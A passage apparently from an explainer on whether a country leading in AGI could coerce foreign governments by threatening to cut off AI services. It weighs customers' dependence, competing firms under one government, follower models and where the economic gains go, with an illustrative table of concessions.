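2. One state controls every provider that could serve the target equally well.
3. The leader's country keeps most of the gains at home, so foreign customers and suppliers matter less to it.

Suppose the leading country produces $30 trillion a year and sells $300 billion of AI abroad. Losing every foreign customer would cost it at most 1% of its output. If AGI multiplies its output by ten but its foreign AI sales by only five, the maximum loss falls to 0.5%. The customers would lose more than before, because they would have closed more offices and handed harder work to AI.

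But as the leader needs its customers less, it also has less reason to keep its promises to them. The table applies the formula for the largest concession to three imaginary cases. The losses and concessions are percentages of the target's annual output.

| Supplier | Loss from a cutoff | Chance after refusing | Chance after conceding | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs its customers | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.8% |
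| Needs them little but keeps its word | 40% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Needs them little and may cut them off anyway | 40% | 60% | 50% | 4% |

A leader that wanted to use its lead to coerce others would therefore have to make its promises believable. It would also have to want something from them, and Leicht mentions land, a military base or a natural resource, none of which AGI could easily replace.

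### Fast followers

Leicht describes how even a lead of a few months could grow. A company with better AI designs a better product first, learns from testing it, and is working on the next version by the time its rivals get the same AI. It may also patent discoveries before others can make them. He doubts this matters much yet, because a few months' head start in research is minor if a new product takes 24 months to reach the market. The head start would matter more if AI also automated factories.

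Followers have kept up well so far. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading models, but that lag would matter more if progress sped up.

For some work, the gap between the leader's models and those of its followers eventually stops mattering. Once a model settles 99.9% of tax returns correctly, a better one can improve at most one return in a thousand, and a follower will reach the same level later. A tax ministry's loss from being cut off would then stop growing, however far ahead the leader was. Armed forces and exporters have to beat their rivals, so their losses would keep growing as the gap widened.

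### Competing firms under one government

Competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keeps prices down, but a single order from Washington could make all three cut off a foreign customer. Competition protects foreign governments mainly because several large companies with customers abroad would have reason to lobby against a cutoff. That protection would weaken if a single project won the race to AGI, or if the companies came to earn most of their money at home.

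A second state that controls AGI is a better safeguard. Forethought thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China would develop superintelligence first. But even if both sold comparable AGI, security concerns might prevent an American ally from using China's and a country close to China from using America's. So whether the premise holds can differ even between neighbouring countries.

### Gains that go to users

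Forethought also gives two reasons to doubt that the leader would keep most of the gains. Companies that make a general-purpose technology often collect only a small part of the value it creates, especially if they compete on price. AI also needs factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands to produce anything valuable, and most of these are outside the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser agree that no single nation would get a windfall from AGI, because cheap and open models would spread the benefits.

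If they are right, the leader would still need foreign partners, and carrying out its threats would still hurt the leader too. But by Hirschman's reasoning about trade, a country could become easier to hurt even as it grew rich from foreign AGI.

The leader could also try to replace its partners, and Leicht warns that the United States would have an incentive to do so by rebuilding its own industry. AGI might quickly design a substitute for ASML's machines, but somebody would still have to build the factories and get them working reliably. Until then, the United States would still have reason to take a Dutch threat to stop deliveries seriously.
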